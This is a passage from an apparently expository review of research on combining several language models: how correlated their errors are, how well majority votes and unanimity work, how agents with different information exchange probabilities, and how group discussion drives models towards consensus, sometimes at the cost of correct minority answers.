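Two studies find similar overlap on other kinds of question. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although for 98.4% of questions at least one model was right. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models forecast the outcomes of 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula, the three forecasts were worth about 1.2 independent forecasts. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but takes it from earlier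 research, so the comparison is loose. Some correlation is also unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

### Choosing models that fail differently

An obvious remedy is to use models from different companies, but it achieves less than designers might hope. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different companies, led by Claude and Gemini. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why the benefit is small. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, they both accept the same false claim at the rate

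p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairs from different families had an average error correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the rate at which both models accepted a false claim was only slightly lower for pairs from different families (8.9% versus 9.8%), and it was slightly higher with another way of reading the verdicts. Under the formula, if each model accepts 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering each model's error rate to 15% at a correlation of 0.36 reduces them to 6.8%.

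Using different models helps when it doesn't mean including weaker ones. Chen found that a group of three similarly accurate models was correct about 2.7 percentage points more often on one set of questions than three samples from the single best model. When Chen formed every possible trio from 15 models of unequal quality, the majority was on average 10 points less accurate than the trio's best member on hard questions, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. A designer can avoid this only if they know which model is best for that kind of question. Without past results to show this, a vote avoids the risk of relying on the worst model alone.

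Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, selected panels of models by how differently they write. They used a standard compression program to compare pairs of responses to the same open-ended prompts. Two responses have a similar structure if they take up much less space when compressed together than separately. After correcting for length and for how often each character occurs, they found that models with less similar responses were less likely to share wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. Panels of five chosen this way gave about 10% fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable panels. This gain is useful because the method needs no answer key, but most of the shared errors remain.

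### Voting with many possible answers

Condorcet's theorem concerns two options, and a vote can be much less useful when there are hundreds. Chang and Chang (2025), in *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence*, gave models 1,500 lists of symptoms to diagnose. The models were right 95–97% of the time when they chose from 30 diseases, but only 73–78% of the time when they had to name the disease themselves, with more than 100 possibilities. In the second task, the majority of 20 votes was right in 73.9% of cases, compared with 72.1% for the best single model, and the voters agreed only 31% of the time.

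Chang and Chang blame the number of possible answers, since votes spread over 100 diseases rarely produce a majority. Open-ended answers can also be hard to count. In one of their cases, GPT-4o's leading diagnosis was dengue, while Gemini's was "viral infection". Dengue is a viral infection, so the two diagnoses are compatible, but a simple count records them as a disagreement.

Voting can still work when there are many possible answers. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe Christian List and Robert Goodin's theorem that the most popular answer in a very large group of independent voters is almost certainly right if each voter is more likely to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one. Suppose 20 independent doctors each have a 30% chance of naming the right disease and a 1% chance of naming each of 70 others. More than half of them will name the right disease only about 2% of the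 time, but it will nearly always get the most votes because the wrong votes are spread across many diseases. Voting fails when the wrong votes concentrate on one tempting answer, or when the symptoms fit several diseases and the doctors lack the test result needed to tell them apart.

Multiple-choice tests can also hide shared failures, because with many models and few options, at least one model is likely to pick the right answer by luck. Chen asked models 79 graduate-level science questions with and without answer options. Each question had at least one model that answered it correctly when options were given, but all the models failed on 10 questions without them.

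### What unanimity and dissent are worth

Unanimity is evidence, but much weaker than the number of votes suggests. Kohli's panel was unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of them. Nine independent judges would have been wrong on only about one in 5,000 unanimous verdicts. If a bug is ten times as harmful as a delay, shipping code requires a credence of at least 10/11, or about 90.9%, that it is correct. Unanimous approval from a panel only as reliable as Kohli's would barely meet that threshold.

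These figures also support convergence. At least one judge dissented on 681 of the 1,000 items, and the majority was right on only 63.1% of those, so unanimous verdicts were safer. But a system that showed users every dissenting vote would interrupt them on about two thirds of the questions, even though the majority would usually be right.

A lone dissent can count for more when models' errors are correlated than when they are independent. Suppose eight models always give the same answer, a ninth errs independently, and each is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. An 8–1 split is then equivalent to a 1–1 split, and the two answers are equally likely. If all nine erred independently, the odds in favour of the eight would be more than 16,000 to 1. In practice, the ninth model may have made a random error, so a dissent deserves a closer look but not automatically more weight in the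 vote.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, tested such a procedure on small open models. Their system finds the step at which the models' solutions diverge, and a separate model compares the reasoning there. On school mathematics problems where the majority was wrong but a minority was right, the system chose the right answer 65% of the time, compared with 7% for a model that judged the competing solutions without this structure. A majority vote is always wrong in those cases. When the majority was right, the system kept its answer 97% of the time. It works best on votes taken before any group discussion, because discussion tends to remove dissent, and it can't help when every model has made the same mistake.

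Gorbett and colleagues offer a way to find some of those unanimous mistakes without an answer key. The designer takes two statements, exactly one of which can be true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72", and asks two models about each statement separately. If both models accept both statements, they share an error. After a correction for models' tendency to say yes, this check caught between 30% and 78% of shared errors. It misses every case in which both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

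### Questions without an answer key

All these measurements rely on an answer key, which can be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 models in its sample answered incorrectly, and attributed some of the models' agreement to flaws in the test. Kohli's key was the majority answer among human annotators, who were sometimes closely divided, so some of the panel's "errors" may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence.

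It is unclear what counts as the same mistake in open-ended work, such as a research report or a plan, because two reports may share one bad assumption and differ in everything else. Kohli tested only classification and choices between two responses, and warns that the correlation may differ when models assess longer writing or review code. A designer therefore can't assume that the 2.18 effective votes Kohli found for sentences also applies to the seven models that check a function.

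Contested moral and political questions raise a deeper problem, because jury theorems assume that there is a correct answer, and some critics deny that political choices have one. Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that this may depend on the wording. Asking British voters whether they "prefer" to stay in the European Union is a question about their wishes, while asking whether membership is "better for the UK" sounds more like a question of fact. Nobody can calculate how correlated the models' errors are without knowing which answers are errors. If nine models give the same verdict on abortion, they might have found the best argument or absorbed the same opinions from the same text, and counting their votes can't show which.

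## Experiments in which agents with different information exchange opinions

Models that see the same evidence often make the same mistakes, so a designer may give each one different evidence. The models then have to share what they know, but they can agree without doing so. Suppose Alice sees one fair coin flip and Bob sees another, and each estimates the probability that the two flips differ. Whatever Alice sees, Bob's flip is equally likely to match or differ, so she says 1/2. Bob says 1/2 for the same reason. They agree at once, as Aumann's theorem requires. Further rounds change nothing, because each would have said 1/2 whatever they saw. If they had told each other "heads" or "tails", both would have known whether the flips differed.

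### When agreement pools information

*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) traces the failure to the two pieces of evidence being complements, which means that each is more useful to someone who has the other. Two pieces are substitutes if each is less useful to someone who has the other. The coin flips are extreme complements. Alice's flip alone does not improve a forecast, but it removes the whole squared error of 1/4 for someone who already knows Bob's. Two people who have read the same report have extreme substitutes, since neither can tell the other anything new. Frongillo and colleagues prove that if the agents' evidence remains substitutable whatever they have already revealed, then agents who nearly agree are also close to the estimate they would reach by sharing everything.

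Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, tested language models in two situations. In one task, one agent knew the connector type, capacity and temperature rating that a customer had ordered, and another knew what the supplier had delivered. When each agent reported only its probability that the delivery matched the order and a formula combined these probabilities, the result was right in 44 of 60 cases. When a fixed rule forwarded the specifications to a model instead, the model was right in all 60. Two of the three models had reported exactly the right probabilities, so bad estimates can't explain their 16 errors. In another task, three agents each read a sensor that was right 70% of the time, and the sensors erred independently. For the same two models, multiplying the agents' odds and correcting for the evidence all three shared gave the exact answer in all 32 cases.

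### Calibration in place of perfect rationality

Aumann's agents are perfect Bayesians with a common prior, and no software meets that standard. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with a condition that a designer can check in a log. In the paper's setting, a doctor and a model take turns predicting an outcome for each new patient, which they later learn. The model is conversation-calibrated if its probabilities are right on average for each combination of its prediction and the doctor's preceding one. For example, among the patients for whom the doctor predicted 0.4 and the model then predicted 0.7, 70% must have the disease. The doctor's replies must meet the same condition.

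This is enough to bring the two parties' forecasts together. For those patients, a forecast of 0.4 has an average squared error of 0.30, and a forecast of 0.7 has one of 0.21. The difference, 0.09, is the square of the gap between the forecasts, and this holds for a gap of any size. So if the two parties differ by more than ε on at least a share δ of patients, the next reply lowers the average squared error by at least δε². As with Aaronson's ideal Bayesians, this limits the conversation to about 1/(δε²) rounds with that much disagreement. Collina and colleagues also show how to convert any model into one that meets the condition, and give a version in which the parties exchange only recommended treatments.

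Forecasts that improve with every disagreement may still leave out most of what the parties know. For example, two people who always say 1/2 about the coins are perfectly calibrated. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a second condition. Whenever some rule that uses both parties' evidence beats a constant guess, a rule that uses only one party's evidence must do so too, at least slightly. The coins don't meet this condition, but rules that add up weighted pieces of evidence always do. As a result, over many questions the parties' final forecasts are about as accurate as the best weighted sum of all their evidence combined. This guarantee is useful for many medical predictions but not for the coins, where the best weighted sum is always 1/2.

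The theory also needs a steady supply of questions whose answers become known, and *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) points out that it assumes cooperative agents who state their true beliefs. Agreement on an action guarantees even less. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) constructs problems in which two agents immediately agree on which action is best but earn a reward of at most 2^(−c/2), where 1 is the highest possible reward and c is the number of bits a well-designed exchange would need. If c is 10, they earn at most about 0.03.

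### Three bits, sent as probabilities or as actions

Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, a team that includes Collina, Goel and Roth, ask what agents lose when they exchange only the actions they prefer. In one of their worked cases there are three hidden bits, b₁, b₂ and b₃, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Alice sees b₁ and b₃, and Bob sees b₂. They must choose between action 0 and action 1, and the probability that action 1 is correct is

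p = 0.5 + 0.20b₁ + 0.15b₁b₂ + 0.10b₁b₂b₃

Suppose the bits are +1, −1 and +1. Then p is 0.45, and someone who knew all three would choose action 0.

If the agents exchange probabilities, Alice begins with 0.70, because the terms that contain b₂ could be positive or negative. Bob infers that b₁ is +1 and uses his own bit to reach 0.55. Alice knows that he would have said 0.85 if b₂ had been +1, so she infers that b₂ is −1 and now knows all three bits. She says 0.45, and they choose action 0.

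If they exchange only actions, Alice says "1". Bob again works out 0.55, so he also says "1". But he would have said "1" at 0.85 too, so Alice learns nothing about b₂ and stays at 0.70, and they choose action 1. The action-only decision differs from the fully informed one whenever b₂ is −1 and b₃ is +1, whatever b₁ is, which happens with probability 1/4. Shi and colleagues prove that exchanging probabilities also recovers all the evidence in longer chains, provided each probability corresponds to only one possible history. Agents who exchange actions repeat the first bit forever if its weight is larger than the second's.

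The mistakes in this example all occur in close cases, where one action is right 55% of the time and the other 45%. The agents who exchange actions choose correctly 70% of the time, compared with 72.5% for those who exchange probabilities. The chain works only because b₁ is informative by itself. If its weight were zero instead of 0.20, Alice would begin with 0.50 whatever she saw, and the conversation would stall as it does with the coins.

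### Correcting a distorted report

The proof assumes that Bob reports the right probability, but language models are often overconfident and tend to lean towards what they have just read. Suppose Bob halves the distance between his true credence and 0.5, then adds the distance between Alice's credence and 0.5. He says about 0.73 instead of 0.55, and about 0.88 instead of 0.85. Alice expects either 0.55 or 0.85, so she takes 0.73 for 0.85 and gets b₂ wrong.

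A program can correct this using a record of earlier conversations. The record would show that action 1 is right 55% of the time when Alice says 0.70 and Bob replies 0.73, so the program could replace 0.73 with 0.55 before Alice sees it. Shi and colleagues train a small neural network to make such corrections from the current report and the previous one. They prove that in their model these corrections recover the correct probability as long as the distortion never turns two different credences into the same report.

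### Two agents with half a map each

The team then tried these messages on a harder task from *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025). In this task, two agents see the same six-by-six maze with different cells hidden, so that together they can see the whole maze. Nearly all of the 32 models that Davidson and colleagues tested did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when working alone.

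Shi and colleagues used mazes with only one correct path. The agents exchanged messages for four rounds before each move, and a single wrong move ended the attempt. Four OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-4.1-mini) each attempted 30 mazes ten times.

| What the agents sent | Result |
|---|---|
| Probabilities as the model stated them | About as good as sending only the preferred move, or worse, for three models; slightly better for GPT-4.1-mini |
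| Shares of ten sampled answers | Better than stated probabilities for GPT-4.1-mini; about the same for GPT-5.4-nano |
| Stated probabilities after recalibration | At least twice the success rate of the uncorrected ones after four rounds, for all four models |
| The full response (two models tested) | Success near zero |

The recalibration result is less impressive than it looks because the correcting network learned from the answers to 100 other mazes and could pick up patterns they all shared. Every maze started at the top left and ended at the bottom right, and the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. Shi and colleagues therefore tried a crude fix. Whenever a model favoured up or left, they replaced its report with equal probabilities for down and right. For GPT-5.4-nano, this worked about as well as recalibration, so much of that model's gain probably came from learning that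 the correct move was usually down or right. For GPT-5, recalibration did slightly better than the crude fix after several rounds. The agents that sent only moves received neither correction, so comparing them with the recalibrated agents is somewhat unfair.

A second experiment avoids this problem. Shi and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on the mazes, so those that sent moves and those that sent probabilities had the same chance to learn the usual direction. The networks that sent probabilities solved more mazes with each round, while those that sent moves did not steadily improve. In one maze, the first agent gave a probability of 49% to moving right and 39% to moving down, the correct move. The second agent gave 89% to down, and the first then raised its own probability for down to 99%. If the first agent had sent only the move "right", its message would not have shown how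 unsure it was.

### Sending the evidence itself

Full responses did very badly even though they contain more information than four probabilities. GPT-5.4-nano could handle the task, since it solved more than 85% of the mazes when it had the whole map. But the other agent's response was reasoning about half a map, which is harder to use than the missing half. Agents can also misread each other's responses, as in a pair Davidson and colleagues describe, where one agent gave positions as row and column and the other read them as column and row. Shi and colleagues also told their models to hurry and limited their reasoning to 2,048 tokens. Such limits can lower accuracy. When Chu and Shen sent a model a complete table of 1,024 entries in a compressed code, it answered 22 of 25 questions correctly with a limit of 4,096 tokens, and all 25 with a limit of 32,768.

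Sharing all the evidence works very well when it consists of a few plain sentences. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 tasks in which the facts that every agent knows favour a wrong answer. In one task, four agents choose which of three places to go to for safety. One knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The two facts rule out the bridge only when combined. Across 15 models, groups were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7%. On 18 of the tasks, making every GPT-4.1 agent disclose all its facts in the first round raised accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6%.

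Li and colleagues also instructed some agents to dissent. With one dissenter among four agents, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 23% to 49%, but Gemini-2.5-Flash's fell from 89% to 31%. Dissent can keep a group from settling too early, but it can also disrupt a group that is already sharing information well. A designer would have to test which effect applies, and it may depend on the task, since ordinary Gemini-2.5-Flash groups scored only 17% on the set of 18 tasks.

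*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecasting system that does the opposite of what Shi and colleagues recommend and hides the agents' probabilities from one another. The designers worried that agents would move towards a number they saw without learning which document lay behind the disagreement. The system divided documents among the agents, which exchanged arguments and the documents they cited. It then averaged their final forecasts and adjusted them for overconfidence. On 250 questions from a prediction market, its average squared error was 13% lower than that of the best competing method, and on a second set of 231 questions it was 18% lower. Most of the benefit of discussion disappeared when all the agents had the same documents.

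### How far the maze results carry

These experiments support having agents send each other calibrated probabilities, even when the system must end with one action. Every conversation in the maze ended with a single move, but a probability of 49% was still worth sending because another agent could correct it. The case for this is strongest when agents can't share their evidence because it is confidential, too long, or hard for the other agent to interpret, like a doctor's impression of how a patient reacts to touch. When the evidence is short and clear, agents should send it along with their probabilities, because two facts that matter only in combination may not change either agent's probability if each agent knows only one of them.

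Each maze move has four options and one right answer, and a designer can easily collect thousands of answers to learn from. Code review is similar where tests exist, and so is diagnosis where doctors later confirm the disease. Research strategies and moral disputes leave no such record of right answers, so nobody could discover that a model's stated confidence of 0.73 should really be 0.55. The maze agents also knew that they held different halves of the map. Agents in a working system may not realise that the others have seen something different, and telling them may not be enough. When Li, Naito and Shirado told GPT-4.1 agents that their information differed, the groups were still right only 37% of the time.

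## Experiments in which models discuss a question before voting

The agents in the maze experiment each held half of a map, so they had information to share. In most experiments on group discussion, all the models see the same question and can share only their answers and reasoning. In the standard procedure, the models answer alone, revise their answers in one or more rounds of discussion, and then vote. Yilun Du and colleagues introduced this procedure in 2023 and reported that it improved factual accuracy and reasoning. Researchers have since used it for mathematics, medical questions and grading other models' work.

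### How much of the gain comes from voting

A group of models that discusses a question and then votes has two advantages over a single model. It produces several answers, and its members can correct one another. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) measured these advantages separately in *Debate or Vote* by comparing discussion with a vote on the models' first answers. They ran five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions, including arithmetic, medicine and formal logic.

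| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Two rounds of discussion, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of discussion, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |

The plain vote did best for both models. For Qwen, most of the gap between the vote and discussion came from arithmetic, where accuracy was 99% with the vote and 76% after two rounds of discussion. Qwen's average on the other six sets was about the same with the vote (73.2%) as with discussion (73.4%). For Llama, the plain vote still did better when arithmetic was excluded.

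### Why beliefs stay flat on average

Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which an agent's belief works like a bag of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back. After each round, it adds one ball for every answer the group gave, including its own, in that answer's colour. If a of its n balls stand for the right answer, and r of the group's N answers are right, its new chance of answering correctly is

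(a + r) / (n + N)

Suppose five agents each start with three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so each is right with probability 0.6. After they answer, each agent adds one ball for each of the five answers. On average, three of the answers are right, so each agent's probability of being right becomes (3 + 3)/(5 + 5), which is still 0.6. It rises to 0.8 if all five are right and falls to 0.3 if all five are wrong, but the average across many discussions stays at 0.6 after this round and every later one.

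Voting still helps such agents. A vote on their first answers is right 68% of the time. A vote after one round of discussion is right 67% of the time, because an unlucky first round misleads all of them at once.

Aumann's ideal agents become more accurate by talking because each learns something about the others' evidence. The agents in this mathematical model have no separate evidence, and they give a wrong answer as much weight as a right one. So the theorem about them doesn't cover an AI model that reads another's reasoning, finds the mistake and disregards the answer. Only experiments can show how often AI models do that.

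### Varied answers and honest confidence

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for conditions under which discussion does improve accuracy. They first sample a large pool of answers and start the discussion from the selection with the most distinct ones, so the right answer is more likely to be present. They prove that this helps if groups with more distinct answers are more likely to end up right.

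That condition won't always hold. If 16 of 20 samples give the answer 12, and the others give 10, 14, 15 and 18, the most varied selection of five contains each answer once. The models would then start with nothing to show that 12 was the clear favourite. Variety should be most useful on hard questions, where the right answer may be rare among the samples. In the discussions that Zhu and colleagues analysed, groups with more varied first answers gained more, and discussion helped more on the harder sets of questions.

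Their other change gives some answers more weight than others. Each model states its confidence from 0 to 10, and training rewards it both for being right and for stating its confidence accurately. If w is the confidence rescaled to between 0 and 1, the reward for accurate confidence is proportional to log(w) when the answer is right and to log(1 − w) when it is wrong. For a model that is right 70% of the time, the average reward is highest when w is 0.7. If w were 0.9, the larger penalty for wrong answers would outweigh the gain from right ones. The training also teaches models to take account of the confidence others state.

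In the bag model, if each right answer adds 1.5 balls and each wrong answer adds half a ball, the average belief in the right answer rises from 0.6 to about 0.71 in one round. It would stay at 0.6 if confidence were unrelated to being right. Zhu and colleagues report that their methods beat both ordinary discussion and majority voting on six sets of reasoning questions. But the training requires questions with known answers, so it is hard to apply to moral disputes or open-ended research.

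Showing models each other's confidence may not be enough to improve their debates much. Wu, Li and Li (2025) tested this in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, using puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and spies may do either. Visible confidence brought only limited gains, perhaps because nobody had trained these models to state it accurately. The models' own reasoning ability and the diversity of the group mattered most. Pressure from the majority also made models less likely to correct errors independently.

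### Seven models judge 600 pieces of code

In Shu's code-checking experiment, almost all the disagreement disappeared in a single round. In each round, every model saw the other six models' latest verdicts, without names and in random order, along with up to 400 characters of reasoning for each, and judged the code again. These are the results for the 291 pieces of code that Shu could follow through all three rounds:

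| | Unanimous | Majority right | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 39.5% | 91.8% | |
| Round 1 | 95.2% | 92.4% | 11.8% |
| Round 2 | 98.6% | 92.4% | 0.7% |
| Round 3 | 99.3% | 92.4% | 0.1% |

The gain in accuracy comes from just two pieces of code, and all the errors left after round 3 were unanimous. In a smaller test on 141 mathematics problems, unanimity similarly rose from 73.8% to 97.2%, and unanimous wrong answers rose from one to seven.

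When a model changed its verdict in the first round, it moved towards the majority of its peers 96.3% of the time. The majority was usually right, and a conciliationist would expect an outvoted peer to move towards the others' view, so this isn't necessarily a fault. But some models gave up objections they should have kept. One found a real bug, then withdrew its objection, writing, "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation." The models changed their verdicts at very different rates, from 0.7% for GLM-5-Turbo to 26.1% for Doubao-Seed-1.6.

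Shu also tested whether outside evidence could still correct the panel after discussion, by replacing one model's vote with the result of running a fifth of the available tests on the code. Replacing a single vote can change the outcome only when the panel is split 4–3. Before discussion, the panel split 4–3 in ten of the 291 cases, and the replacement could correct the majority in two of them without overturning any correct verdict. After one round of discussion, only two 4–3 splits remained, and the replacement changed neither outcome. Losing two corrections is a small loss, but a designer could have avoided it without extra work by running the tests before the discussion.

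### What made the models agree

The models might have agreed because of each other's arguments. To test this, Shu repeated the first round of discussion with different information and compared the results on 280 pieces of code.

| What each model received before judging again | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet (the original verdicts) | 43.2% |
| Only a request to take a second careful look | 83.6% |
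| Random verdicts with stock explanations | 78.2% |
| The other models' real verdicts, without reasons | 89.6% |
| The real verdicts with reasons | 93.9% |

Rereading the code privately produced about four fifths of the rise in unanimity. Seeing the real verdicts added 6 percentage points, and seeing the reasons added another 4.3, with a margin of error from 0.7 to 8.1. So the models would have dropped most of their original disagreement just by rereading the code, and conformity explains less of the change than the first table suggests.

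The random verdicts were meant to test whether models follow a majority even when its verdicts are unrelated to the code. Each verdict had an 82% chance of being "correct". When models changed their minds, 89.5% of the changes went towards the random majority, which Shu takes as evidence that the random verdicts steered them. But with six such verdicts, the majority verdict is "correct" about 99% of the time when there is no tie, so the models may simply have become more lenient on a second look. A fairer test would show half the models a majority for "correct" and the other half a majority for "incorrect".

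### The contested cases that disappeared

Shu started with 600 pieces of code and ended with 291 because the analysis dropped a piece whenever any of the seven models failed to give a readable verdict. Pieces were more likely to be dropped in the first round of discussion if the models had been closely divided or the majority had been wrong. Of the 277 pieces lost in that round, 31.1% had split the models 4–3, compared with 3.7% of those that remained. The original majority had been right on 70.8% of the lost pieces and 92.0% of the rest.

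One model, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved in 256 of the 277 losses. When Shu left it out, unanimity among the other six still rose from 55.4% to 95.3% in one round, so the collapse doesn't depend on that model, although only 298 pieces of code lasted through all the rounds. Both results come mostly from easy code, and a discussion of the hardest cases might have ended differently.

Ignoring such losses overstates the effect of discussion. Comparing all 600 pieces before discussion with those that remained after one round shows unanimity rising from 25.0% to 93.8%, about 13 points more than the rise when the same 291 pieces are compared before and after. The panel's original majority was wrong on 29% of the pieces that later produced an unreadable response, so a system could treat such a response as a reason to run more tests.

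### Discussion compared with private reflection

Shu's results suggest that models would mostly agree without talking to each other. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) found much less agreement without discussion in *Who Convinced Whom?*. They compared discussion in groups of three copies of a small open model with private reflection, in which each copy reconsidered the question for the same number of rounds without seeing the others' answers. On questions on which the copies initially disagreed, 94–99% of groups were unanimous after twelve rounds of discussion, compared with about 36% after reflection.

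The two studies' figures cover different sets of questions. Shu's figure of 83.6% includes code on which the models agreed from the start. The models initially disagreed on 159 pieces of code, and after a private second look they agreed unanimously on at least 71% of those, still about twice the rate that Batra and colleagues found.

Randomness probably explains much of the remaining difference. Shu ran the models at temperature zero, while Batra and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0, so each round of their reflection was partly a new random draw. If three copies each choose one answer with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3, all three will agree only 37% of the time, however often they reconsider privately. Reading each other's responses can let them coordinate on one answer. The number of possible answers may matter too, since Shu's models had only two verdicts available.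 Neither study tested these explanations.

The gains in accuracy were again small. Compared with a vote on the first answers, discussion added 1.2 percentage points for two models and a statistically uncertain 0.5 points for the third. It also made unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 points more common than they were after reflection. On the questions that had divided the three copies, they had only 1.02 to 1.07 effective votes after twelve rounds of discussion, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after reflection. When a group went from a 2–1 split to unanimity, it adopted the original majority's answer 73–83% of the time.

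For the Qwen model, discussion had its largest effects on questions without an agreed answer. It raised unanimity by 34 points on public policy and by 37 points on moral trade-offs, such as whether a school should group pupils by ability when this raises average results but widens the gap between the top and the bottom. Without an agreed answer, there is no way to tell whether these groups became more accurate. A user who saw only the final answers would think the model had a settled view, although separate copies had given conflicting answers before the discussion.

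### Whether the models were persuaded

Batra and colleagues also examined when models changed their answers. They made each model choose right after reading the other answers, before it could write any reasoning. When Qwen changed its answer during discussion, this early choice matched its final answer 65.4% of the time, compared with 22.3% when it changed its answer during reflection. For Llama, the figures were 52.4% and 35.4%. In many cases, then, the reasoning in the transcript may justify a choice the model would have made without it.

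The models may still have considered one another's arguments. When the Qwen model read only the others' reasoning, without the line stating the final answer, its preference moved about twice as far as when it read only the answers. Shu found that reasons added little, but cut each explanation to 400 characters, which may explain the apparent conflict. Reasoning also tends to reveal the answer it supports, so deleting the last line doesn't fully separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the answer.

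A peer's stated track record on similar questions also influenced the models, more than its status did. A professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. This is roughly what Elga's rule recommends. However, the track records were invented, so the experiment shows only that models respond to such claims, not that they can judge reliability themselves. A designer who includes track records in the discussion should take them from real results.

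### When discussion increases disagreement

Discussion can also increase disagreement. In *The Consistency Illusion*, Wang and Yang (2026) had three copies of a larger open model, Qwen 2.5 72B, answer medical questions and then discuss them for one round. After discussion, the share of questions on which all three copies gave different answers, leaving no majority, rose from 0.4% to 15.2% on one set of 500 questions and from 5.6% to 14.2% on a second set. Accuracy barely changed on either. When they repeated the test with Llama 3.3 70B on 100 questions, only 2% ended without a majority.

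Wang and Yang's main concern is that models can agree on an answer for incompatible reasons. In one example, three copies all recommend the drug atropine for a patient with a dangerously slow heartbeat, but each gives a different account of how it works, and the accounts can't all be true. To measure this, they used software that compares the steps in each pair of explanations. After discussion, the software found fewer contradictions between copies that agreed, but the average similarity of their explanations also fell slightly, from 0.80 to 0.79 on the first set and to 0.77 on the second. The fall in contradictions may not be real, because the measure leaves out questions without a majority answer, which were more often the hard ones.

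Wang and Yang then required each copy to state a specific claim, name a medical fact that supports it, and say whether it agreed with a particular claim by another copy. On the first set, the share of questions without a majority fell to 0.4%, and the average similarity rose to 0.91. Accuracy was 2.4 points lower than after ordinary discussion on both sets with Qwen, and 6 points lower with Llama, although these differences could be due to chance. Requiring compatible explanations therefore made the group easier to audit but did not make it more accurate.

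In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) report another case of falling agreement. They tested groups of ten copies of small models on hard arithmetic problems. For Ministral-3-8B, 42.3% of the copies supported the most popular answer after discussion, compared with 55.2% after private self-correction. Copies that had the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading the others' work.

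The type of answer may explain part of this. A panel of seven that can only answer "correct" or "incorrect" always has a majority for its members to join. Ten copies working on an arithmetic problem may produce ten different numbers, so each copy then reads a lot of faulty working, and no answer is clearly the most common. On multiple-choice science questions, Ministral's agreement was about the same with or without discussion. But two other models agreed more after discussing the same arithmetic problems, so the model matters as well.

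Instructions may also help preserve disagreement. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) gave three models from different companies distinct roles, including a "rigorous auditor" meant to resist conformity. After two rounds of discussion, the models were still split 2–1 on 39.1% of 1,754 questions. The study had no comparison group without roles, so it's unclear how much of the disagreement came from the instructions and how much from using different models.

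### Correct answers that the group rejects

A group of models can produce the right answer and still vote for a wrong one. Bertalanič and Fortuna measured how often this happened after discussion. They also compared the group's accuracy with that of copies that privately corrected their own work before voting.

| | At least one copy right | Group right after discussion | Group right after private self-correction |
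|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Arithmetic, Ministral-3-8B | 53.0% | 20.7% | 48.3% |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B | 48.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% |
| Science, Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
| Science, Ministral-3-8B | 81.0% | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Science, Llama-3.1-8B | 69.3% | 45.0% | 47.7% |

The gap between the first two columns ranges from 5.7 to 32.3 points. It overstates how much knowledge the groups discarded, especially in science, where at least one of ten copies guessing at random among four options would be right 94% of the time. Some gap would also exist without discussion, because a vote can pick only one answer.

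The last column is a better guide to the effect of discussion. Private self-correction did better than discussion in all six tests, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. It also used less than half as much text. Bertalanič and Fortuna also tried replacing the other copies' reasoning with reasoning about unrelated problems. Qwen's accuracy on arithmetic was then 63.2%, higher than the 58.8% it achieved after reading relevant work. These were all small models, and each saw only a short extract of the others' reasoning, so discussion might work better with stronger models and longer extracts.

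### Recording answers before discussion

These experiments suggest that a system should record each model's answer before that model sees any other answer or reconsiders its own. The record should also include the model's reasons and its credence. This takes almost no extra work, because the standard procedure already produces independent answers. Shu recommends running outside checks at this stage, while a split vote can still show where they are needed.

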